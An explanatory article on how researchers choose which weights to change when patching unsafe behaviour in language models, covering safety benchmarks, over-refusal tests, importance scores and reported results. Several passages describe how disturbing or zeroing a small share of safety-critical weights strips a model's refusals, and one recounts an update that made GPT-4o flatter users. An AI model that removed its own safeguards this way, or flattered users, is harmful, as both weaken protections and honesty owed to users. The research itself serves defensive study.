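# Choosing which weights to change when patching unsafe behaviour in language models

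## What is a safety patch, and what can it damage?

A safety patch is a change to a trained language model's weights that corrects unsafe behaviour without retraining the whole model. The weights (also called parameters) are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its output. Nearly all research on such patches uses open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) with 1 to 14 billion weights.

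Suppose a chat model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but answers when a user hides the request inside a role-play. An engineer patches the model so that it refuses the disguised request too, but it now also refuses a programmer who asks "How can I kill a Python process?", meaning how to stop a running program. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured this side effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*. One existing patching method trains the model in reverse on harmful answers, which makes them less probable. It cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 21% to 10%, but raised the refusal rate on harmless questions with alarming wording from 8% to 35.2%.

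### How developers correct deployed models

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) argue for patches because vendors typically release major versions once or twice a year and known faults remain unfixed in between. Their patch puts 50 learned vectors in front of every prompt, which adds about 0.003% to the parameters of Llama-2-7B and leaves the existing weights unchanged. "Patch" in this literature therefore covers more than edits to weights.

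The large developers train updates into their models more often than that argument assumes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each involved new post-training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model on ideal answers and then applied reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates the model's responses and adjusts the weights to make highly rated ones more likely. In April 2025 one of these updates made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their impulses. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

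OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors to a reward intended for one optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, yet during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples with and without the personality's prompt. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool. The habit was harmless, but it shows that a trained change can spread well beyond the condition that produced it.

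Anthropic describes similar remedies for the alignment failures it found in its Claude 4 models: changes to safety-training data, training environments and rewards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI systems proposed the methods and data, but the correction was still made through post-training. None of these accounts reports a patch to selected weights, so on the public evidence, selective patching remains a research technique.

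### Weights, matrices and layers

A model stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix $W$ turns a list of input values $x$ into a list of output values $y$:

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j$$

Row $i$ of the matrix produces output $i$, and the single weight $W_{ij}$ sets how strongly input $j$ contributes to it.

Nearly all large language models use a design called the Transformer. It represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, also called the MLP. The model adds each block's output to the list that entered the block, so each layer revises the list instead of replacing it.

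Attention moves information between tokens. Three matrices, $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$, compute a query, a key and a value for each token. Stacked over all tokens, these form $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, give the standard formula:

$$H = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each token's query matches every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from getting too large, and the softmax turns them into proportions that sum to one. Each token then receives a mixture of the values in those proportions. Through this mixing, the word "process" can change how the model interprets a sentence containing "kill".

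The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants. Researchers often interpret the block as a memory: a row of $W_1$ responds to some pattern in the input, and the matching column of $W_2$ contributes the associated content to the output. Llama models use a variant with three matrices, usually called gate, up and down. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that located unsafe knowledge in feed-forward layers, and their own method edits both kinds of block.

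### A patch as a weight difference

Fine-tuning a model changes its weights a little. Write $\theta$ for all the weights of the original model and $\theta'$ for those of the fine-tuned one. The weight difference is $\Delta = \theta' - \theta$, and an editor can add it back in whole or in part:

$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = \theta + \lambda\,(m \odot \Delta)$$

The number $\lambda$ scales the patch. The mask $m$ holds a 1 for every weight that the editor may change and a 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If a weight was 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.46 after it, its difference is 0.06. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the patched weight is 0.43 if its mask entry is 1 and 0.40 if the entry is 0.

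Because a difference is a table of numbers, an editor can compute it on one model and add it to another of the same architecture. This is attractive when a customer has fine-tuned a model for a particular field and damaged its tendency to refuse unsafe requests. Wu and colleagues tested plain addition on three kinds of fine-tuned model. The unsafe rate, meaning the share of queries with an unsafe response, fell from 0.802 to 0.020 in coding models and from 0.471 to 0.042 in mathematics models. In medical models, which had the lowest unsafe rate before the patch, it rose from 0.083 to 0.233.

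### Three aims that pull against each other

Zhao and colleagues set three aims for such a correction: the model should give fewer unsafe answers, avoid refusing harmless requests, and keep its utility, meaning its performance on tasks unrelated to safety. Their own method also tries to reduce over-refusal below the original level, which is more than most editors attempt. The literature on model editing states the ideal more strictly. In Wu and colleagues' version, the editor minimises the model's error on the inputs that the edit concerns, subject to the condition that $f_{\theta^*}(x) = f_\theta(x)$ for every other input $x$, where $f_\theta$ is the model before the edit and $f_{\theta^*}$ the model after it. Nobody can check that condition for every possible prompt, so editors test a sample. Any unintended change in behaviour counts as interference.

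A patch meant to stop unsafe behaviour can also affect harmless prompts. If it changes the weight $W_{ij}$ by $\delta$, then output $i$ changes by $\delta x_j$ on every prompt for which $x_j$ is not zero, whatever the user's intent. Questions about killing a person and killing a process share many input values, so an edit that pushes the model towards refusing the first will tend to push it towards refusing the second, unless the editor finds weights whose inputs differ between the two.

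Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, looked for this sharing inside Llama-2-7B-Chat and another 7-billion-weight model, Vicuna. They asked each model to classify sentences as safe or unsafe, then estimated how much the word "kill" contributed to the verdict by multiplying attention values by the gradient of the loss. The word contributed about the same amount in safe and unsafe sentences, and a system prompt that stressed safety increased its contribution in every layer. The experiment used a classification task, and a large gradient does not prove that the word causes refusals, but the result is consistent with the models' observed behaviour.

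Models that reject more toxic prompts usually reject more safe ones too. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rejection rates. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found a partial exception in GPT-4, which refused all but one of the unsafe prompts and answered nearly all the safe ones, apart from some about privacy. A model can therefore refuse most unsafe prompts while still answering most safe ones. Whether changing a few weights in a trained model can achieve this is a harder question.

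A safety patch can damage utility in the same way. A model needs ordinary language ability to understand a harmful request, and Li, Su and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that the weights that matter most for safety partly overlap with those that matter for ordinary instructions.

### Measuring unsafe answers

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour $y$ and $N$ test prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as

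$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's response of $T$ tokens and the classifier $c$ returns 1 if the response carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Their benchmark contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that include an image. Some come with supporting material, such as a voter's profile to go with a request for a manipulative e-mail, which makes the answer hard to replace with a web search.

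Much of the patching literature uses an older set, AdvBench, which consists of short harmful instructions. Early work with it scored responses by substring matching, which counted an attack as a success if the response contained no stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". This method is quick but unreliable, because a model may apologise and then comply, or avoid the phrase and produce nothing harmful. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of generated tokens alone could shift the measured attack success rate by up to 30%, because a longer response has more room for a refusal phrase. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and tested their classifier on difficult cases, including responses that begin with a refusal and then comply. They also counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work.

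So a reduction within one paper means much more than a comparison between papers. Zhao and colleagues, for example, take their questions from AdvBench but score the responses with a trained classifier, and they report separate results for questions used to train the correction and for new ones. Another group's "AdvBench" figure may be based on the same questions but measured differently.

### Measuring needless refusals

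XSTest, from Röttger and colleagues, is one of three common tests of over-refusal, which differ a lot in difficulty. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten types, including homonyms ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), questions about harmless targets, such as killing weeds, and questions about fictional characters. It also has 200 contrasting unsafe prompts, to catch models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything. Evaluators separate full refusal from partial refusal, in which the model declines and then helps anyway. With its original system prompt, Llama-2-70B-Chat fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused 21.6%. Without that prompt, it fully refused 14% and partially refused 15.6%.

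OKTest has 300 safe questions. Shi and colleagues collected over a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write harmless questions around them, and checked the results by hand. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 45.7% of the questions, while Zhao and colleagues report 4.67% for the same model on the same test. The system prompt is a likely cause, given its effect on XSTest, but the two groups also judged refusals differently: one used GPT-4 and the other a human annotator. The gap is larger than most of the improvements reported in patching papers, so a before-and-after comparison is of little use unless everything except the patch stays fixed.

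OR-Bench-Hard-1K is much harder than XSTest. Cui and colleagues had one language model generate toxic prompts and rewrite each into five harmless but borderline ones. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. About 80,000 passed, and the hard set keeps about 1,000 of these that several of the largest or newest models had refused. One asks about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries, whereas XSTest asks what suicide is. Llama-3-70B answers nearly everything in XSTest but refuses 37.7% of the hard set, and Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses 87.4%. These rates are higher than an ordinary user would see, because the prompts were selected for having been refused. Cui and colleagues also estimate that a filter like theirs lets through roughly 2% of prompts that are in fact toxic. The hard set can show whether a patch reduces unnecessary refusals when the model already answers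 nearly everything in XSTest. It can also reveal damage that XSTest misses, since a patch that causes no new refusals there may still make the model refuse more borderline prompts.

### Measuring utility

For utility, editors mostly reuse standard examinations. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K of school-level mathematics problems in words. Perplexity needs no questions at all. It measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text:

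$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_N$ are the tokens of the text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A sharp rise after a patch means that the patch has damaged the model's language. A stable value doesn't rule out other damage, because a model can still write fluently after losing its ability to do arithmetic or starting to refuse harmless requests.

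Average test scores can also hide damage. The reverse training that made Llama-2-7B-Chat so quick to refuse lowered its average across the knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests only from 40.35 to 39.02, but its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10, fell from 6.01 to 4.01.

### What an editor can select

A mask can work at several scales. Li and colleagues compare methods at four, and the dimensions of Llama-2-7B show how much these scales differ in size.

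| Unit | What the editor selects | Size in Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | One entry of a matrix | 1 number |
| Row or column (often called a neuron) | All weights that produce one output value, or all that read one input value | 4,096 weights in an attention matrix |
| Layer | An attention block and a feed-forward block together | About 202 million weights |
| Low-rank component | One column multiplied by one row, added to a matrix | 8,192 numbers for an attention matrix |

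Low-rank components come from LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes a matrix $W$ and learns an update $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. The update is the sum of a few components, each a column of $B$ multiplied by a row of $A$. One component takes only 8,192 numbers to store but can change all 16.8 million entries of an attention matrix, so a small patch file can still change many weights.

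Choosing among the finer units lets an editor avoid weights that serve other behaviours, but it requires billions of separate decisions. Each decision is based on an importance score, which estimates how much the unit matters to a behaviour. There are only 32 whole layers to choose from, but every layer contains weights that the model also uses for grammar, facts and arithmetic.

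## How is a weight's importance for safety scored?

Importance scores estimate, for all the weights at once, how much changing each one would affect the safety of a model's answers. The estimates usually come from a small set of prompts and answers called the calibration data. Testing every weight directly would be impractical, because a model has billions of them and each test would require changing one weight, generating answers to a set of harmful prompts and judging them.

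### Gradient times change

Let $S(\theta)$ measure a model's safety, for example as the average probability that its answers to harmful requests are safe. If an editor adds a small change $\Delta\theta_i$ to each weight $\theta_i$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the effect:

$$S(\theta+\Delta\theta) - S(\theta) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\Delta\theta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}$$

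The gradient $g_i$ is the rate at which safety $S$ rises as weight $i$ increases. If the gradient is 0.6, adding 0.05 to the weight should raise $S$ by about 0.03. Backpropagation, the algorithm developers use in training, computes the gradients for all weights in one backward pass through the model.

The other factor in each product is $\Delta\theta_i$, how far the weight will move. Nobody knows this before the patch exists, so every score relies on an assumption about it. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier scores by their assumptions. Ranking weights by the gradient alone means assuming that they all move by the same amount. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight itself, which is the right product if the patch sets the weight to zero. The paper's own score, Expected Safety Impact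 (ESI), is based on the assumption that a weight moves in proportion to a standard deviation.

The expansion replaces a curve with its tangent, so it is reliable only for small changes, and setting a large weight to zero is a large one. It also becomes less informative when a model already refuses nearly everything. If the probability of a safe answer is 0.999, its gradients are all close to zero, although a larger change to the weights might still remove the refusal.

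### Magnitude and Wanda

The simplest score is the weight's magnitude, $I_i = |\theta_i|$. It uses no calibration data, so it cannot distinguish weights that matter for safety from weights that matter for other tasks, such as arithmetic. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline.

Wanda comes from research on pruning, which removes weights to make models smaller. It multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the input that the weight reads:

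$$I_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2, \qquad \lVert X_j\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t x_{jt}^2}$$

Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero subtracts $W_{ij}x_{jt}$ from output $i$ at each token $t$ of the calibration data, where $x_{jt}$ is the value of input $j$ at that token. The layer's other outputs don't change. The Wanda score is the L2 norm of these changes across tokens, with no Taylor approximation.

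The score measures a change in the output of one matrix, which may not affect whether the model refuses. It relates to safety only through the calibration data. Qi and colleagues apply Wanda to AdvBench prompts and count only the inputs at the answer tokens. A weight can still get a high score because the model needs it to write any English sentence, including a refusal.

### Scores from the gradient of a loss

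Most gradient scores measure safety indirectly, through the model's loss on a safe answer that somebody has written in advance:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x)$$

The loss falls as the safe answer $y_{\text{safe}}$ to prompt $x$ becomes more probable. The plain gradient score is $|\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta_i|$. SNIP, another pruning score, is

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

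where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the calibration prompts. It estimates how much the loss would change if the editor removed the weight.

Fisher information averages squared gradients:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Fisher information is strictly defined using answers $y$ sampled from the model itself, but in practice editors often use answers from a dataset. To second order, a small change $\Delta\theta_i$ in weight $i$ shifts the probabilities of the model's answers by about $\tfrac12 F_i\,\Delta\theta_i^2$, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Ranking weights by $F_i$ therefore assumes that every weight changes by the same amount, as ranking by the plain gradient does, but $F_i$ measures any shift in the answers, whether towards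 safety or away from it.

Whether a score drops the sign before or after averaging also matters. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 0.3 on prompts about weapons and −0.3 on an equal number of prompts about fraud. Its average gradient is zero, so a score that averages first is also zero. SNIP takes the absolute value for each prompt and Fisher information takes the square, so the two gradients don't cancel. Such a weight is of little use to an editor who wants to raise safety on all prompts with one change, but it matters to one who wants to know which weights are dangerous to disturb.

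### Expected Safety Impact

ESI changes both factors of the product:

$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S(\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

Qi and colleagues calculate $S$ using a judge model instead of a prepared answer. The model under study answers harmful prompts from AdvBench in its own words, and the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, estimates the probability that each answer is safe. $S$ is the average of those probabilities. The judge can score any form of refusal as safe, whereas the loss on one written refusal captures only that wording.

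It is difficult to get a gradient through the text. At each step, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the drawn token, and occasionally swaps it for another. The judged score therefore moves in jumps, but backpropagation needs a smooth function.

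The Gumbel-Softmax relaxation smooths the jump. If one adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit, choosing the token with the largest total is equivalent to drawing a token with the model's own probabilities. The relaxation replaces that choice with a softmax:

$$\tilde{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{l+g}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $l$ is the list of logits, $g$ the Gumbel noise (not the gradient $g_i$) and $\tau$ a temperature. If the logits plus noise for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives proportions of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.2 gives about 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0, which is close to choosing a single token but still varies smoothly with the weights. The judge receives this blend instead of a single token.

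The judge may also divide text into different tokens from the model under study. Qi and colleagues connect the two vocabularies with a matrix $\mathbf{M}$ that holds a 1 wherever two tokens are the same string and a 0 elsewhere, so a token without an identical counterpart contributes nothing. With $N$ answers, the chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta S \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial P(\text{safe}\mid \tilde{y}_n)}{\partial \tilde{y}_n}\cdot \mathbf{M}\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde{y}_n}{\partial\theta}$$

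The other factor, $\sigma(\theta_i)$, is less clear. Qi and colleagues compute it from a single checkpoint (one saved copy of the model), where each weight has only one value. The deviation must therefore describe a group of weights, but they don't state which group. The most likely group is the matrix that contains the weight, because they justify the factor by noting that weights have different distributions in different modules and layers. If so, all weights in a matrix share one deviation. ESI then ranks the weights within a matrix by gradient alone, and the deviation only affects the priority of one matrix over another.

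The deviation is meant to estimate how far fine-tuning will move a weight. This is an assumption, because the values in a trained matrix can be widely spread even when fine-tuning moves each of them very little.

| Score | Calibration data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | None | Reading the weights |
| Wanda | Prompts and answers | Forward passes only |
| Plain gradient, SNIP, Fisher information | Prompts and answers | A forward and a backward pass for each example |
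| ESI | Harmful prompts and a judge model, without prepared answers | Generating answers, then a backward pass through the judge and the model |

Memory can be a bigger constraint than time. A full set of gradients takes up about as much memory as the weights, and for a model with 70 billion weights that is more than an ordinary graphics processor can hold. Qi and colleagues score one layer at a time and keep only the highest-scoring candidates, so they can handle a model of this size on a single processor.

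### A worked example

Suppose three weights are 2.0, 0.1 and −0.5, with gradients of 0.02, 0.6 and 0.2, input sizes of 1, 3 and 10, and deviations of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.1. For simplicity, this example uses the same gradients for every score and treats them as coming from a single prompt, although SNIP takes its gradients from a loss and ESI takes them from a judge.

| Score | Weight 2.0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight −0.5 |
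|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | **2.0** | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Wanda | 2.0 | 0.3 | **5.0** |
| Plain gradient | 0.02 | **0.6** | 0.2 |
| SNIP | 0.04 | 0.06 | **0.10** |
| Fisher information | 0.0004 | **0.36** | 0.04 |
| ESI | 0.001 | **0.30** | 0.02 |

An editor who can change only one weight would choose the first if scoring by magnitude, the second by ESI, and the third by Wanda or SNIP. Each choice is right under its own assumption. If the edit sets weights to zero, changing the third has the largest predicted effect. If the edit moves each weight by its deviation, changing the second does. That second prediction may be inaccurate, though, because it uses an approximation meant for small changes, and a step of 0.5 is five times the weight's present value.

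The absolute value hides whether removing a weight would raise or lower safety. In the example, the third weight has the highest SNIP score, but setting it to zero should make the model safer. Doing so adds 0.5 to the weight, which with a gradient of 0.2 should raise safety by 0.10. The sign of the change is essential for an editor who plans to delete weights, or to protect the weights that produce refusals. It doesn't matter for an editor who will train the selected weights, since training can move them either way.

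### Testing the scores with noise

Qi and colleagues compared ESI with its rivals by adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the highest-scoring weights. If a score has found weights that matter for safety, disturbing them should raise the attack success rate by more than disturbing others. They computed the scores on AdvBench and tested the disturbed models on the text behaviours of HarmBench and on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, full compliance, counted as a successful attack. The HarmBench results for noise on 1% of weights are:

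| Model | No noise | Random weights | Best rival score | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.0% | 13.4% | 19.2% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% | 45.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.2% | 47.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 33.1% |

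All seven are instruction-tuned models, and several are much larger than is usual in this research. SNIP was the best rival on every model except Qwen3-30B. On Llama-3-8B, Wanda reached 36.8% and the plain gradient 32.4%. Adding noise to even the 0.1% of weights that ESI selected raised that model's attack success to 42.4%. When Qi and colleagues replaced the judge, Llama-Guard, with GPTFuzz, a classifier built on a different kind of model, the results for 1% of weights changed by at most 2.7 percentage points.

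An attack counts as successful only if the model fully complies, so the increase cannot come from models that merely write nonsense. The gap over random choice is also far too large to be chance. It is harder to tell from this test whether ESI is a better guide for patching than SNIP, because Qi and colleagues do not state the size of the noise. If they added equal noise to every weight, the plain gradient should be the better score according to the Taylor argument. If they scaled the noise to each weight's deviation, they tested the scores under the same change that ESI assumes. SNIP and Wanda both predict the effect of removing a weight, but this test added noise instead. ESI also differs from SNIP in both the judged score and the deviation, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

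The test shows that the selected weights are sensitive, but the Taylor derivation doesn't fully explain why. Gaussian noise normally has a mean of zero, so to first order its average effect on safety is also zero, and some random draws should make the model safer while others make it less safe. Yet attack success rose in every model and, for ESI, with every increase in the share of disturbed weights. A consistent rise has to come from the curvature that the first-order expansion leaves out.

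### Scoring whole rows

The simplest way to score a neuron (a whole row or column) is to add up the scores of its weights. Another is to remove the neuron and measure what happens. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who studied reverse training, do this with harmful prompts:

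$$I_N(x) = \lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x)\rVert_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of numbers output by the neuron's layer when the model processes prompt $x$, and $h_{\setminus N}(x)$ is that output with neuron $N$ set to zero. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its score exceeds a threshold on every prompt in the set. The method doesn't require answers or gradients.

Removing neurons one at a time would be extremely slow, since a model of this size has over a million. Zhao and colleagues therefore compute the effects in parallel. In a feed-forward block, removing hidden value $h_l$ takes away $h_l$ times the weights that read it in the down matrix, so the score is

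$$I_l = |h_l|\,\lVert W^{\text{down}}_{l}\rVert_2$$

The score applies Wanda's reasoning to a whole neuron, multiplying the size of the input by the size of the weights. In attention, the score measures how far the softmax proportions move when the neuron's share of the product $QK^\top$ is subtracted.

As a check, they set about 0.5% of neurons to zero in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The average attack success rate rose from 4.2% to 87.2%, compared with 6.0% when they removed the same number of random neurons. They judged the answers by keywords, which is unreliable, but the average score on a knowledge test and a mathematics test fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%, which suggests that the model had not simply broken down. In Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate rose from 19.0% to 82.8%. However, in the noise test by Qi and colleagues, the same scoring method was the weakest of the rival methods on that model,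 with 28.5%. The two groups used different ways to disturb the neurons and grade the answers, so a scoring method's ranking depends heavily on how it is tested.

The formula measures how much the layer's output changes for any reason, and the prompts are all harmful, so it can't distinguish safety neurons from neurons that the model needs to read any English sentence. Zhao and colleagues found that the safety neurons for English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese typically overlap by less than 30%. They interpret this as evidence that each language has its own safety mechanism, but the overlap would also be low if the formula were partly selecting neurons that process each language.

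### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Attribution methods trace a particular output of the model, such as the logit of the next token, back to the components that produced it. Integrated gradients deals with the plateau problem that weakens ordinary gradients. It increases the component's value $z$ from zero to its actual size and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = z_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(tz)}{\partial z_i}\,dt$$

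Suppose a component has the value $z = 2$, and the output $F$ equals $z$ up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. The gradient at 2 is zero, so gradient times value is also zero, even though removing the component would lower the output from 1 to 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

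Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the chosen output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, going backwards:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{W_{ij}x_j}{\sum_k W_{ik}x_k}\,R_i$$

$R_i$ is the relevance assigned to output $i$. If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to an output with relevance 10, they receive relevance 6 and 4. In this basic form, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but practical versions add small terms to avoid dividing by nearly zero and use special rules for attention.

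Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared these methods with simpler scores by deleting the rows that each score ranked lowest, which should do little harm if the score is accurate. They first tested the effect on general language, not safety. Deleting the lowest 5% of rows raised Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity from 16.5 to 21.1 with relevance propagation and 24.8 with integrated gradients. Perplexity rose to 844 with a row version of Wanda, 993 when rows were chosen at random and about 13,100 with magnitude, so deleting the rows with the smallest weights did more harm than deleting random ones.

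The row version of Wanda adds up $|W_{ij}|$ times the typical size of input $j$ over the whole row, so its failure here doesn't show that Wanda fails for single weights. The methods with better results also need more computation. Relevance propagation takes one backward pass per example, and integrated gradients takes 16, because Eswar and colleagues evaluate the path at 16 points.

### Contrasting harmful and harmless prompts

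A high attribution on a harmful prompt may only mean that the row helps the model read the prompt. Eswar and colleagues therefore use 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt, they calculate a margin, which is the logits of tokens that open a refusal ("Unfortunately") minus the logits of tokens that open a compliant answer ("Sure"). They then use attribution to give each row a signed relevance to that margin and keep the negative part, which identifies rows that push towards compliance.

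They convert these values into percentile ranks within each layer and subtract:

$$C_i = \text{rank}_i(\text{harmful}) - \text{rank}_i(\text{harmless})$$

A row at 0.95 on harmful prompts and 0.94 on harmless ones gets only 0.01, because it encourages compliance with everything. A row at 0.90 and 0.20 gets 0.70. Setting the highest-scoring rows to zero should make the model refuse harmful requests without making it refuse others. (The full score also subtracts a penalty for rows that matter to ordinary language.)

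On Llama-3.1-8B, edits based on these attributions raised the refusal rate for hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95%. The unedited model refused at most 48.8% of prompts in any category. Selecting rows by their average activation instead lowered refusal of hate prompts from 48.8% to 12.4%. This shows that strongly active rows are a poor guide to refusal, but the baseline uses neither attribution nor contrast, so it doesn't isolate the effect of contrast.

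The contrast removes only what the paired prompts have in common. Needless refusals stayed at or below 8% on the matched harmless prompts, but rose from 30% to at least 57% on the borderline questions in OR-Bench's hard set. If a patched model should still answer questions about killing a Python process, the harmless examples need to include questions of that kind.

The same idea works for models that handle both images and text. *Safe Vision Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* (2026) scores weights by comparing the activations that safe and unsafe content produce.

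### Where the scores place safety

Studies differ a lot on where the important weights are. With ESI, the important weights of dense models, which use all their weights for every token, are mostly in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices of the attention blocks and in the feed-forward blocks. Zhao and colleagues find safety neurons mainly in the attention blocks, which hold 77% of them in Llama-2-7B-Chat even though the feed-forward blocks contain more than twice as many weights as the attention blocks. Their results also point to earlier layers. Removing the safety neurons in the first 10 layers almost completely eliminated refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, and removing those in the first 16 layers did the same in Llama-3-8B.

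Eswar and colleagues find the opposite split between attention and feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B, 77.6% of the top 1% of rows by relevance propagation are in the gate and up matrices of the feed-forward blocks, and about 15% are in attention. Those two matrices contain two thirds of all the rows in the model, so this concentration is weaker than it looks. Relevance propagation favours late layers in this model, whereas integrated gradients favours early ones.

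The disagreement comes partly from what each group looked for. Zhao and colleagues selected neurons whose removal changes how the model processes harmful prompts, and removing them destroyed refusals. Eswar and colleagues instead selected rows that push the model towards compliance, and refusals appeared when these were removed. These neurons and rows could easily be in different parts of a model. The measurements also favour different blocks. Zhao and colleagues' attention formula measures changes in softmax proportions, while their feed-forward formula measures changes in the block's output, so the balance between attention and feed-forward neurons depends on the thresholds chosen.

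Mixture-of-experts models replace the single feed-forward block in each layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights for any one token. Qi and colleagues find that in such models the weights with high ESI shift to the experts in late layers. Some shift towards feed-forward weights would appear even if importance were spread evenly, because the experts contain most of the model's weights. This does not explain the shift towards late layers, since the layers are all about the same size. An editor who has found a dense model's safety weights in its middle layers therefore cannot assume that they are in the same layers of a mixture-of-experts model and has to compute the scores again.

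## Which of the scored weights should be changed, and how many?

An importance score ranks the weights, but an editor still has to decide how many to change. The usual threshold is a fixed share, such as the top 1%, or about 65 million weights in the layers of Llama-2-7B. A safety score alone is a poor guide to which weights to change, because many of the highest-ranked weights also help the model read questions and write sentences. Editors therefore also give each weight a utility score, computed on calibration data unrelated to safety, and use it to decide which weights to leave unchanged.

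### Subtracting the weights that matter for utility

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, combine the two rankings by set difference:

$$S(p,q) = S^{s}(q) \setminus S^{u}(p)$$

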